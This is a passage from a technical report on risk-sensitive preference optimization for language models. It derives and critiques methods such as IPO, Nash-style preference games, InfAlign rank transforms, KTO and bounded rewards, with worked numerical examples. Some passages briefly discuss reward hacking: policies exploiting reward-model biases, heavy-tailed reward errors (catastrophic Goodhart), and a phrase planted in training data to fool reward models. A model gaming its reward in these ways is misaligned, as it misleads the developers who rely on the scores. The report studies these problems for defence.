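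SLiC-HF, an earlier method, uses a hinge loss and so learns only which response the majority prefers. The survey writes IPO's loss as $(z-1)^2$, which doubles the best margin, as halving $\beta$ would.

### Risk over the comparison response

Now replace the mean over comparison responses by a risk functional:

$$s_\rho(y) = \rho_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(p(y\succ y'))\big].$$

Since $\mu$ is fixed, $s_\rho(y)$ is one number per response, and the only optimum is the Gibbs policy for it, as with uncertain rewards.

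With the logit and the Bradley–Terry model, the translation property gives

$$s_\rho(y) = \rho_{y'\sim\mu}\big[r(y) - r(y')\big] = r(y) + \rho_{y'\sim\mu}\big[-r(y')\big].$$

The second term does not depend on $y$, so it cancels in the normalization. Every $\rho$ with the translation property, including a quantile, therefore gives the same policy, the same DPO loss and, up to a constant, the same implied reward. In the example, entropic risk with $\lambda = 1$ gives scores of 0.651, −0.349 and −4.349. Each is 0.449 below its risk-neutral score, so the gaps between them are still 1 and 4.

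With the identity, the comparison response is no longer a subtracted constant, so the gaps can change. The probabilities in this table are for $\beta = 0.5$.

| Functional over $y'$ | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (IPO) | 0.209 | 0.416 | 0.415 | 0.546 | 0.040 |
| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.231 | 0.347 | 0.423 | 0.533 | 0.044 |
| CVaR, $\alpha \leq 0.3$ | 0.231 | 0.262 | 0.419 | 0.528 | 0.052 |

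The harmful response C becomes more common as risk aversion grows. The developer here is averse to facing a strong opponent, and the strongest opponent is A. Against A, response B wins 27 percent of comparisons and C wins 1 percent, a smaller gap than the one between their average win rates. Aversion to bad answers is a different preference, and it made C less common.

The order of the responses is the same throughout this table, as it must be under the Bradley–Terry model. A response with a higher reward is more likely to win against every possible opponent, so any monotone functional gives it a higher score. The order can reverse only if the preferences do not fit the model.

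Suppose people compare a bold answer and a careful answer against other answers, of which 75 percent are vague and 25 percent are expert. The bold answer beats a vague one with probability 0.9 and an expert one with probability 0.1. The careful answer beats them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The bold answer has the higher average win rate, 0.70 against 0.575, but at $\alpha = 0.25$ its CVaR is only 0.1, against 0.5 for the careful answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO multiplies the reference odds of the bold answer over the careful one by about 3.5, while the CVaR version divides them by about 55.

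This reversal depends on applying $\rho$ to the win probabilities, which developers can estimate only from several ratings of each pair or from a model of people's preferences. A monotone $\rho$ applied to raw results never reverses IPO's ranking, because each result is a win or a loss and its distribution depends only on the average win rate.

### Whether a fixed Ψ can express entropic risk

The objective of Azar and colleagues is linear in the policy apart from the penalty, so it would be a convenient replacement for entropic risk over the sampled response, which can have several optima. The entropic optimum scores a response by $-\tfrac1\lambda e^{-\lambda(r(y)-\eta^*)}$, where the level $\eta^*$ depends on the optimal policy itself. One choice of $\Psi$ comes close:

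$$\Psi_\lambda(q) = -\frac1\lambda\Big(\frac{1-q}{q}\Big)^{\lambda}.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, $(1-p)/p = e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}$, so the mean over comparison responses is

$$s(y) = -\frac1\lambda\,e^{-\lambda(r(y)-\eta_\mu)}, \qquad \eta_\mu = \frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[e^{\lambda r(y')}\big].$$

This is the right function of the reward, but it measures gains and losses from $\eta_\mu$ instead of $\eta^*$. With $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\lambda = 1$, $\eta_\mu$ is 1.349, while $\eta^*$ is 1.276 at $\beta = 4$. The two policies almost agree, with A having probability 0.385 under $\Psi_\lambda$ and 0.381 under entropic risk.

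No fixed $\Psi$ can match for every $\beta$, because the scores $s(y)$ do not depend on $\beta$ once $\mu$ and $\Psi$ are fixed. Under entropic risk with $\lambda = 1$, the score gap between A and B rises from 0.83 at $\beta = 4$ to 0.99 at $\beta = 1$, because a lighter penalty allows a better policy and so raises the level. The gap from $\Psi_\lambda$ is 0.90 at every $\beta$, so it is correct for only one $\beta$ between 1 and 4.

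Drawing the comparison responses from the policy itself makes the level $\eta_\mu$ depend on the policy, but the level is still wrong. It is then the risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the policy's reward, which lies above the mean, while $\eta^*$ is the risk-averse certainty equivalent, which lies below the mean. The two are equal only if all responses the policy can produce have the same reward. One could correct the level by rescaling $\Psi_\lambda$ by $e^{\lambda(\eta^*-\eta_\mu)}$ for each prompt and each $\beta$, but that requires finding $\eta^*$ first.

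### Risk-sensitive preference games

Comparison responses drawn from the policy itself are the basis of Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. Each tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference. Horwitz and colleagues replace the expected win rate in this game by a risk-adjusted one, $\rho_{y'\sim\pi'}[p(y\succ y')]$, where $\pi'$ is the opponent. At an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy,

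$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\Big(\frac1\beta\,\rho_{y'\sim\pi^*}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]\Big).$$

The implied reward is the risk-adjusted win rate against the policy's own responses. In the running example with $\beta = 0.5$, the equilibrium policy assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.420, 0.539 and 0.041 under the mean, and 0.419, 0.528 and 0.052 under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$.

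The translation property makes it possible to train a single model. In the ordinary game one player's win is the other's loss, but risk aversion breaks this balance. If a fair coin gives one player 0 or 1 and the other the negative of that amount, the CVaR of the worst half is 0 for the first player and −1 for the second. But the second player's payoff for response $y$ is minus the probability that the opponent's response $y'$ beats it, which equals $p(y\succ y') - 1$. By the translation property, the two players' risk-adjusted scores for the same response and opponent differ by exactly 1. This constant cancels in the normalization, so both players face the same problem, and one model can play against its own samples.

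Horwitz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if $\beta$ is large enough compared with the distortion that risk aversion introduces. They also state in Theorem 1 that it is unique for every positive $\beta$, but their proof assumes this, and it is false in general. Suppose the reference policy produces four responses, $a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2$, equally often. People are indifferent between the two $a$'s and between the two $b$'s. They prefer $a_1$ to $b_1$, $b_1$ to $a_2$, $a_2$ to $b_2$, and $b_2$ to $a_1$, each with probability 0.9.

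Without risk aversion, the reference policy is the only equilibrium at every $\beta$. Against a policy that produces only $a$'s in equal shares, an $a$ wins half the time against each of them, while a $b$ wins either 10 or 90 percent of the time. A risk-averse player therefore prefers the $a$'s. By symmetry, the player prefers the $b$'s against a policy that produces only $b$'s. For entropic risk with $\lambda = 10$ and $\beta = 0.05$, there are three equilibria of this symmetric kind: the reference policy, one that gives the $a$'s 99.9 percent of the probability, and one that gives the $b$'s 99.9 percent. The last two appear when $\beta$ falls below about 0.093.

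### Which risks move the optimum

Horwitz and colleagues allow for risk over prompts, sampled pairs, judges and opponents, and only the last two change the solution, as noted earlier. Their loss shows why. With risk only over the opponent, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')}\Big[\Big(\ell_{\pi_\theta}(y) - \ell_{\pi_\theta}(y') - \frac1\beta\big(s_\rho(y) - s_\rho(y')\big)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $s_\rho$ is the risk-adjusted win rate. Both terms inside the square are differences of a single function of the response, so one policy makes the loss zero for every pair at once. Emphasizing difficult prompts or pairs cannot change where a nonnegative loss is zero. The same argument fails for the ordinary IPO loss on single labels, which never reaches zero when people disagree.

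Risk over judges and opponents, by contrast, changes $s_\rho$ itself. In the earlier example, eight of ten groups value A at 3 and two value it at −2. Against opponents from the reference policy, A has an average win rate of 0.673 and B has 0.484. If the developer instead scores each response by its win rate in its worst fifth of groups, A gets 0.252 and B gets 0.434, so B ranks above A. A developer can apply both risks, but the result can depend on which one comes first.

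Horwitz and colleagues also derive a "DPO" version, in which the opponent is always the reference policy. It keeps the squared loss and applies entropic risk to the raw win probability, so it is IPO with $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. They justify the name by saying that under the Bradley–Terry model the average win rate is equivalent to the reward, up to a constant. In the running example the win-rate gaps are 0.209 and 0.416 and the reward gaps are 1 and 4, so the two rank the responses the same way but do not differ by a constant. Using the logit of the win probability instead would give DPO's target, and risk over the opponent would then have no effect.

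Estimating $s_\rho$ requires several opponents per response, because a risk functional of a single sample is just that sample's value. As with small reward-model ensembles, the estimate of the entropic value is too high on average. With $m$ opponents this bias is proportional to $1/m$, and more training steps do not remove it. Horwitz and colleagues track the bias with a running average and subtract it. In a simulated game with 15 opponents per step, this lowered the final squared error from about $10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$.

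### Tests on safety data

Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned language models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with judgments of both helpfulness and harm. They compared each model's answers with those of eight opponents: five versions of the starting model at different sampling temperatures and three other models. An answer counted as a win only if a language-model judge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. The table gives the percentage of wins on the worst eighth of prompts for models trained with the risk-adjusted IPO loss.

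| Risk over the opponent | Random prompts | Safety and helpfulness conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean) | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic, $\lambda = 5$ | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic, $\lambda = 10$ | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
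| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.125$ | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

The table supports a weaker claim than that of Horwitz and colleagues, who call the evidence for risk adjustment "unambiguous". Only entropic risk with $\lambda = 10$ beat the risk-neutral model on all four kinds of prompt, and the reported margins overlap in every column. The other three settings did better than the risk-neutral model on random and conflicting prompts and slightly worse on both kinds of harmful prompt. Each figure comes from 100 samples.

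The models in the table also differ in more than risk aversion, since the risk-neutral one was trained against one opponent per response and the risk-averse ones must have been trained against several. Averaging over more opponents reduces noise in the training signal even without risk aversion, so a fair baseline would use the mean over the same number of opponents. Horwitz and colleagues found that risk aversion did not lower average performance on random prompts, and that the risk-averse models' safety win rates were 1 to 3 points higher than the risk-neutral model's.

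The table also measures a different tail from the one that training targeted. Training made the models averse to strong opponents, while the evaluation measures results on bad prompts. The theory does not directly link the two, and in the three-response example, aversion to strong opponents made the harmful answer more likely. A gain on difficult prompts may still be real, but only an experiment that varied the two kinds of risk separately could identify its source.

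## Reward transformations and the risk attitudes they correspond to

Many training methods change the reward model's score and then solve the ordinary KL-regularized problem. The optimum is then the Gibbs policy $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the transformed reward. Aversion to the risk in the sampled response leads to a policy of the same form, so many transformations correspond to an attitude to risk. They fall into three kinds, according to what determines a response's score:

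- a fixed utility depends on the reward and on a level that the developer chooses before training;
- a centered utility, which entropic risk and CVaR produce, measures the reward from a level that the trained policy itself determines;
- a rank transformation depends only on the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower.

Derivations and numbers without a named source are this report's own.

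### A fixed utility: log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response with reward $r_{\text{ref}}$. Their goal is a policy that samples from the reference policy's responses given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p(\text{good}\,|\,y)$, and raising the second factor to the power $1/\beta$ adjusts its strength. Matching this to the Gibbs form under the Bradley–Terry model gives

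$$g(y) = \log p(\text{good}\,|\,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(y) - r_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The slope of the log-sigmoid is $\sigma(r_{\text{ref}} - r)$, the probability that the reference response would win. This slope is close to 1 for poor responses and close to 0 for excellent ones, so the log-sigmoid is a smooth version of the capped reward that CVaR produces.

For a utility $u$, the ratio $-u''/u'$ measures local risk aversion. For entropic risk, it equals $\lambda$ everywhere. For the log-sigmoid, it is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, so the developer is nearly risk-neutral when rewards are far below the reference level, has a risk aversion of one half at that level, and approaches the risk aversion of entropic risk with $\lambda = 1$ far above it.

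Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by about 10, and the log-sigmoid multiplies them by about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell such responses apart.

The reference level, like the CVaR level in the two-stage repair, has to vary by prompt. For harmlessness, it was the reward of a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of reward under the reference policy, estimated from 64 sampled responses per prompt. On the Anthropic dialogues, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence, according to two judges. It also produced fewer answers that exploited the reward model's biases, such as a bias toward formatting everything as a list.

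Neither half of the method worked alone. Subtracting the reference level without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because the level is a constant that cancels in the normalization. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference level of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward.

The method also combines several criteria. If judgments on each criterion are independent given the response, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the log-probability that the response is good on all of them. If one response beats the references 90 percent of the time on each of two criteria, and another beats them 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other, the two have the same sum of raw rewards. The sum of log-sigmoids, however, favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at $\beta = 1$.

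### When a fixed utility and a risk functional agree

Let $\pi_c$ be the Gibbs policy for $u(r - c)$ with a fixed level $c$. The optimum for an optimized certainty equivalent with utility $u$ is $\pi_{\eta^*}$, so freezing the level at $c = \eta^*$ gives it exactly. For any other level, $\pi_c$ can be a stationary point of the risk-averse objective only if $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[u'(r-c)] = 1$, meaning that $c$ is the reference level of the policy's own rewards. (This assumes that $u$ is smooth and strictly concave and that at least two rewards differ.)

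The reverse also holds. Let $g$ be any smooth, increasing, concave transformation, and let $\pi$ be its Gibbs policy with coefficient $\beta$. Choose $c$ so that $g'(c) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[g'(r)]$. Such a $c$ exists between the smallest and largest rewards, because the average slope lies between the extreme slopes. Now define

$$u(z) = \frac{g(c+z) - g(c)}{g'(c)}, \qquad \beta' = \frac{\beta}{g'(c)}.$$

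This $u$ satisfies $u(0) = 0$ and $u'(0) = 1$. Because $u(r-c)/\beta'$ equals $g(r)/\beta$ minus a constant, $\pi$ is also the Gibbs policy for $u(r-c)$ with coefficient $\beta'$, and it meets the condition on the level. Every fixed transformation of this kind therefore gives a stationary policy for some risk-averse developer with a larger or smaller KL coefficient.

In the three-response example, the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards is 2. The log-sigmoid with $r_{\text{ref}} = 2$ and $\beta = 4$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.354, 0.606 and 0.040. The average slope is 0.66, so this policy is the optimum of a risk-averse objective with level 1.34 and KL coefficient 6.06.

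A single hard cap on the reward corresponds to many risk attitudes. With the reward capped at 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.2, the policy is the CVaR optimum for every $\alpha$ between about 0.005 and 0.22, provided that $\beta = 0.2/\alpha$. For example, it is the optimum for $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 4$.

The advantage of a fixed utility is that its objective is linear in the policy apart from the KL penalty, so it has one optimum that changes smoothly with $\beta$. In the earlier two-response example, the share of bad responses under entropic risk with $\lambda = 10$ jumps between practically zero and 46 percent at $\beta \approx 1.337$. If we freeze the level at 0.5, the share rises smoothly with $\beta$ and reaches 10 percent only at $\beta = 6.8$.

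A risk functional has the advantage that its level adapts when $\beta$ or the rewards change. For entropic risk with $\lambda = 1$ in the three-response example, the level is 1.276 at $\beta = 4$ and 1.451 at $\beta = 1$. Keeping the old level after lowering $\beta$ to 1 gives A a probability of 0.535, compared with 0.574 at the true optimum. If every reward rises by 3, keeping the level fixed shrinks the implied gap between A and B from 0.83 to 0.04, while the risk functional gives the same policy. A level taken from the reference policy's samples, as in the log-sigmoid method, adjusts to changes in the reference policy and constant shifts in the reward, but not to changes in $\beta$.

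### Replacing the reward by its rank

Developers often use best-of-N sampling, drawing $N$ responses from a trained model and returning the one with the highest reward. An attacker can do the opposite, asking for a harmful answer $N$ times and keeping the worst result. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a model for the procedure that will be applied to its responses. They maximize the probability that its output after the procedure beats the reference policy's output after the same procedure, minus a KL penalty.

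Their method replaces the reward of a response by its rank $C(y)$, the share of the reference policy's responses with a lower reward, counting ties as half. In the example the ranks of A, B and C are 0.85, 0.40 and 0.05. The ranks do not change if one applies any increasing function to the reward. If no two responses have the same reward, the rank of a reference sample is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For a transformation $\Phi$ of the rank, the normalizer is then

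$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}\,du,$$

which is the same for every prompt, reward model and reference policy. Developers can therefore compare transformations by numerical integration without training a model.

Choosing $\Phi(u) = u$ gives IPO's objective, since the rank is the average win rate when the reward model decides each comparison. Choosing $\Phi(u) = \log u$ gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,C^{1/\beta}$. When $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, this policy is the distribution of best-of-N samples.

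The risk attitude of a rank transformation depends on the reference policy's reward distribution, which determines how rank varies with reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-N sampling equals the Gibbs policy for the raw reward only if the reward is a constant plus $\beta(N-1)$ times the logarithm of the rank, in which case best-of-N sampling is risk-neutral. If reference rewards instead follow a logistic distribution with scale 1 centered at $r_{\text{ref}}$, the rank is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, and best-of-N sampling is the log-sigmoid method with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$.

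To find the best transformation for a given procedure, Balashankar and colleagues differentiate the win rate with respect to the policy. Let $F(u)$ be the probability that the trained policy produces a response with rank at most $u$. Differentiating their formulas gives the slopes

$$\Phi'_{\text{best}}(u) = N^2\,u^{N-1}F(u)^{N-1}, \qquad \Phi'_{\text{worst}}(u) = N^2\,(1-u)^{N-1}\big(1-F(u)\big)^{N-1}.$$

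For $N = 1$ both slopes are 1, which is IPO. For $N = 4$ and a policy close to the reference, the worst-of-N slope is 16 at the bottom rank and 0.25 at the median, so nearly all the training pressure falls on the worst responses. Because $F$ depends on the solution, the equations are solved by iteration. For $N = 4$, the simpler functions $e^{10u}$ and $-e^{-10u}$ do almost as well.

The table applies these functions to the three-response example. The coefficient in each row gives the same KL divergence from the reference, about 0.107.

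| Score | $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1.83 | 0.459 | 0.531 | 0.010 |
| Log-sigmoid, $r_{\text{ref}} = 2$ | 1.35 | 0.439 | 0.555 | 0.006 |
| Entropic risk, $\lambda = 1$ | 6.7 | 0.361 | 0.639 | below 0.0001 |
| Rank | 0.54 | 0.513 | 0.448 | 0.039 |
| $e^{10u}$ of the rank, for best-of-4 | 5,200 | 0.522 | 0.410 | 0.068 |
| $-e^{-10u}$ of the rank, for worst-of-4 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.0003 |

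C is four times as common under the plain rank as under the raw reward, because its rank is only 0.35 below B's, while B's is 0.45 below A's. The best-of-4 policy produces C even more often. This does little harm if the developer really returns the best of four samples, since a user then sees C only when all four are C. But an attacker who draws four samples from that policy gets C at least once about 24 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the worst-of-4 policy.

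Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S models and estimated each rank from 100 reference samples per prompt. Compared with the best competing method, the win rate after best-of-N sampling was up to 3 percent higher for helpfulness and up to 8 percent higher for summarization, and the worst-of-N win rate was up to 5 percent higher for harmlessness. Some gain was expected because the competing methods did not target these procedures. The judge was another reward model, which agreed with human labels 76 to 78 percent of the time.

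They also report that calibrated reward models, which output ranks, are harder to fool with a phrase planted in the preferred training responses. Converting scores to exact ranks never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so any such improvement in comparing pairs must come from how they trained or approximated the calibrated model.

### Distortion risk measures

Some risk measures also weight outcomes by rank. A distortion risk measure averages the quantiles $Q(t)$ of the reward with a weight function $\varphi$ that integrates to 1:

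$$\rho_\varphi(X) = \int_0^1 \varphi(t)\,Q(t)\,dt.$$

A constant weight across reward quantiles gives the mean, and a weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ gives CVaR. The weight $N(1-t)^{N-1}$ at quantile level $t$ gives the expected worst reward among $N$ samples. Weight functions that decrease in $t$ are risk-averse.

When the distortion measure acts on the sampled response, its influence function again gives the implied reward:

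$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \int^{r(y)}\varphi\big(F_{\pi^*}(t)\big)\,dt + \text{constant},$$

where $F_{\pi^*}(t)$ is the probability that the trained policy earns at most $t$. The slope of the score at a given reward is the weight for that reward's rank under the trained policy. InfAlign ranks responses under the reference policy, which does not change during training.

Unlike ranks, distortion measures also preserve the size of reward differences. Under the expected worst of four samples, the implied gap between B and C is $4(1-q)^3$ times their reward gap, where $q$ is the probability of C. When C is rare, the implied gap is about 16 if C's reward is −3 and about 124 if it is −30.

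The worst-of-N objective in InfAlign uses a response's rank among both reference samples and the trained policy's samples. A response of reference rank $u$ beats the worst of $N$ reference samples with probability $1 - (1-u)^N$, and the objective is the expected value of this probability for the worst of $N$ samples from the trained policy. The objective is therefore a distortion risk measure of a fixed function of the reference rank. It is also convex in the policy, so it may have several local optima after the KL penalty is subtracted. Using the fixed function $-e^{-10u}$ as the reward instead avoids this problem.

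### The value function in KTO

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gambles, combines a value function with a weighting function. The value function measures outcomes relative to a reference point and is steeper for losses than for gains. The weighting function distorts cumulative probabilities, as a distortion risk measure does. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases its training loss on the value function alone. It omits the weighting function because people do not see a language model's full distribution of responses.

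KTO learns from single responses labeled desirable or undesirable. It applies a logistic value function to the implied reward. For a desirable response, the value is $\sigma(\beta[\ell(y) - K])$, where $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio and the reference point $K$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference. For an undesirable response, the value is $\sigma(\beta[K - \ell(y)])$.

KTO averages this value over the labeled data, whereas a risk functional evaluates the rewards of the policy's own samples. To see what KTO learns, let $p$ be the share of raters who label a response desirable, and let $w_D$ and $w_U$ be the weights on the two labels. With $K$ held fixed, the response's average value is a constant plus

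$$\big[w_D\,p - w_U(1-p)\big]\,\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(y) - K]\big).$$

Training raises the log-ratio if $p$ exceeds $w_U/(w_D + w_U)$ and lowers it otherwise, without stopping at any finite value. The weights set how much approval a response needs for its log-ratio to rise. Unlike under entropic risk, the log-ratio is not an invertible transformation of the reward.

The value function is also convex in losses, so its slope falls as responses get much worse, while the slope of the entropic utility grows. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Those results support training on simple labels, but the experiments did not test aversion to rare bad answers.

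### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Suppose the reward model's score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every $t > 0$, its probability of exceeding $x$ is larger than $e^{-tx}$ for all large enough $x$. If $U$ is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{U/\beta}]$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the Gibbs policy does not exist.

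*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high mean score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The construction makes scores above a threshold $t$ occur with probability $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the mean. If scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference policy and $c = 10$, the KL divergence is about 0.08 for $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.00015 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. In the second case the policy behaves like the reference policy in all but one answer in 100,000, so the true utility hardly changes if it is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

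A transformation that is bounded above prevents this. If $g \leq M$ for every response, then

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g/\beta}\big] \leq e^{M/\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \leq \frac{M - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]}{\beta},$$

however heavy the tail of the error. The second bound follows because $\beta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \beta\log Z$ and $\beta\log Z$ is at least the reference mean of $g$. Phan and colleagues give the special case of rewards between 0 and a maximum. No response becomes more than $e^{M/\beta}/Z$ times as likely as before. For the plain rank with $\beta = 0.5$ this factor is 2.3, so even a response with an absurdly high score gains little. The log-sigmoid and a hard cap are also bounded above. By contrast, Mroueh notes that ordinary reward models have no upper bound, because a linear layer produces the score.

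The bound has to apply to each response's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded function of the mean score does not help, because a policy can reach a high mean with almost no KL penalty, and the objective then provides no incentive to improve true utility.

Risk aversion over the sampled response does not bound the objective either. The utilities for entropic risk and CVaR are bounded above, but their level $\eta$ can rise without limit. Any monotone risk functional assigns a value of at least $\eta$ to the reference policy restricted to responses that score above $\eta$. The KL divergence of this policy is $\log(1/P(U > \eta))$, which for a heavy tail is smaller than $\eta/(2\beta)$ once $\eta$ is large enough. The objective is then at least $\eta/2$, so it has no upper limit. With the tail $1/t^2$ and $\beta = 4$, restricting the policy to scores above 1,000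 gives an objective of at least 944.

A finite normalizer does not guarantee a useful policy. As $\beta$ falls toward zero, the rank and log-sigmoid policies concentrate on the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of responses above a threshold returns to the reference average as the threshold rises. With a hard cap at $c$, the policy instead approaches the reference policy restricted to scores of at least $c$, so a moderate cap limits how strictly the policy selects for high scores even when $\beta$ is very small.

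Kwa and colleagues tested whether two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores of 16,000 chat-model responses looked approximately normal. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found one that a chat model would almost never produce. Using it in 1 percent of answers would raise the mean score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Both tests suggest light tails, but a sample gives little information about scores too rare to appear in it, and other reward models may behave differently.
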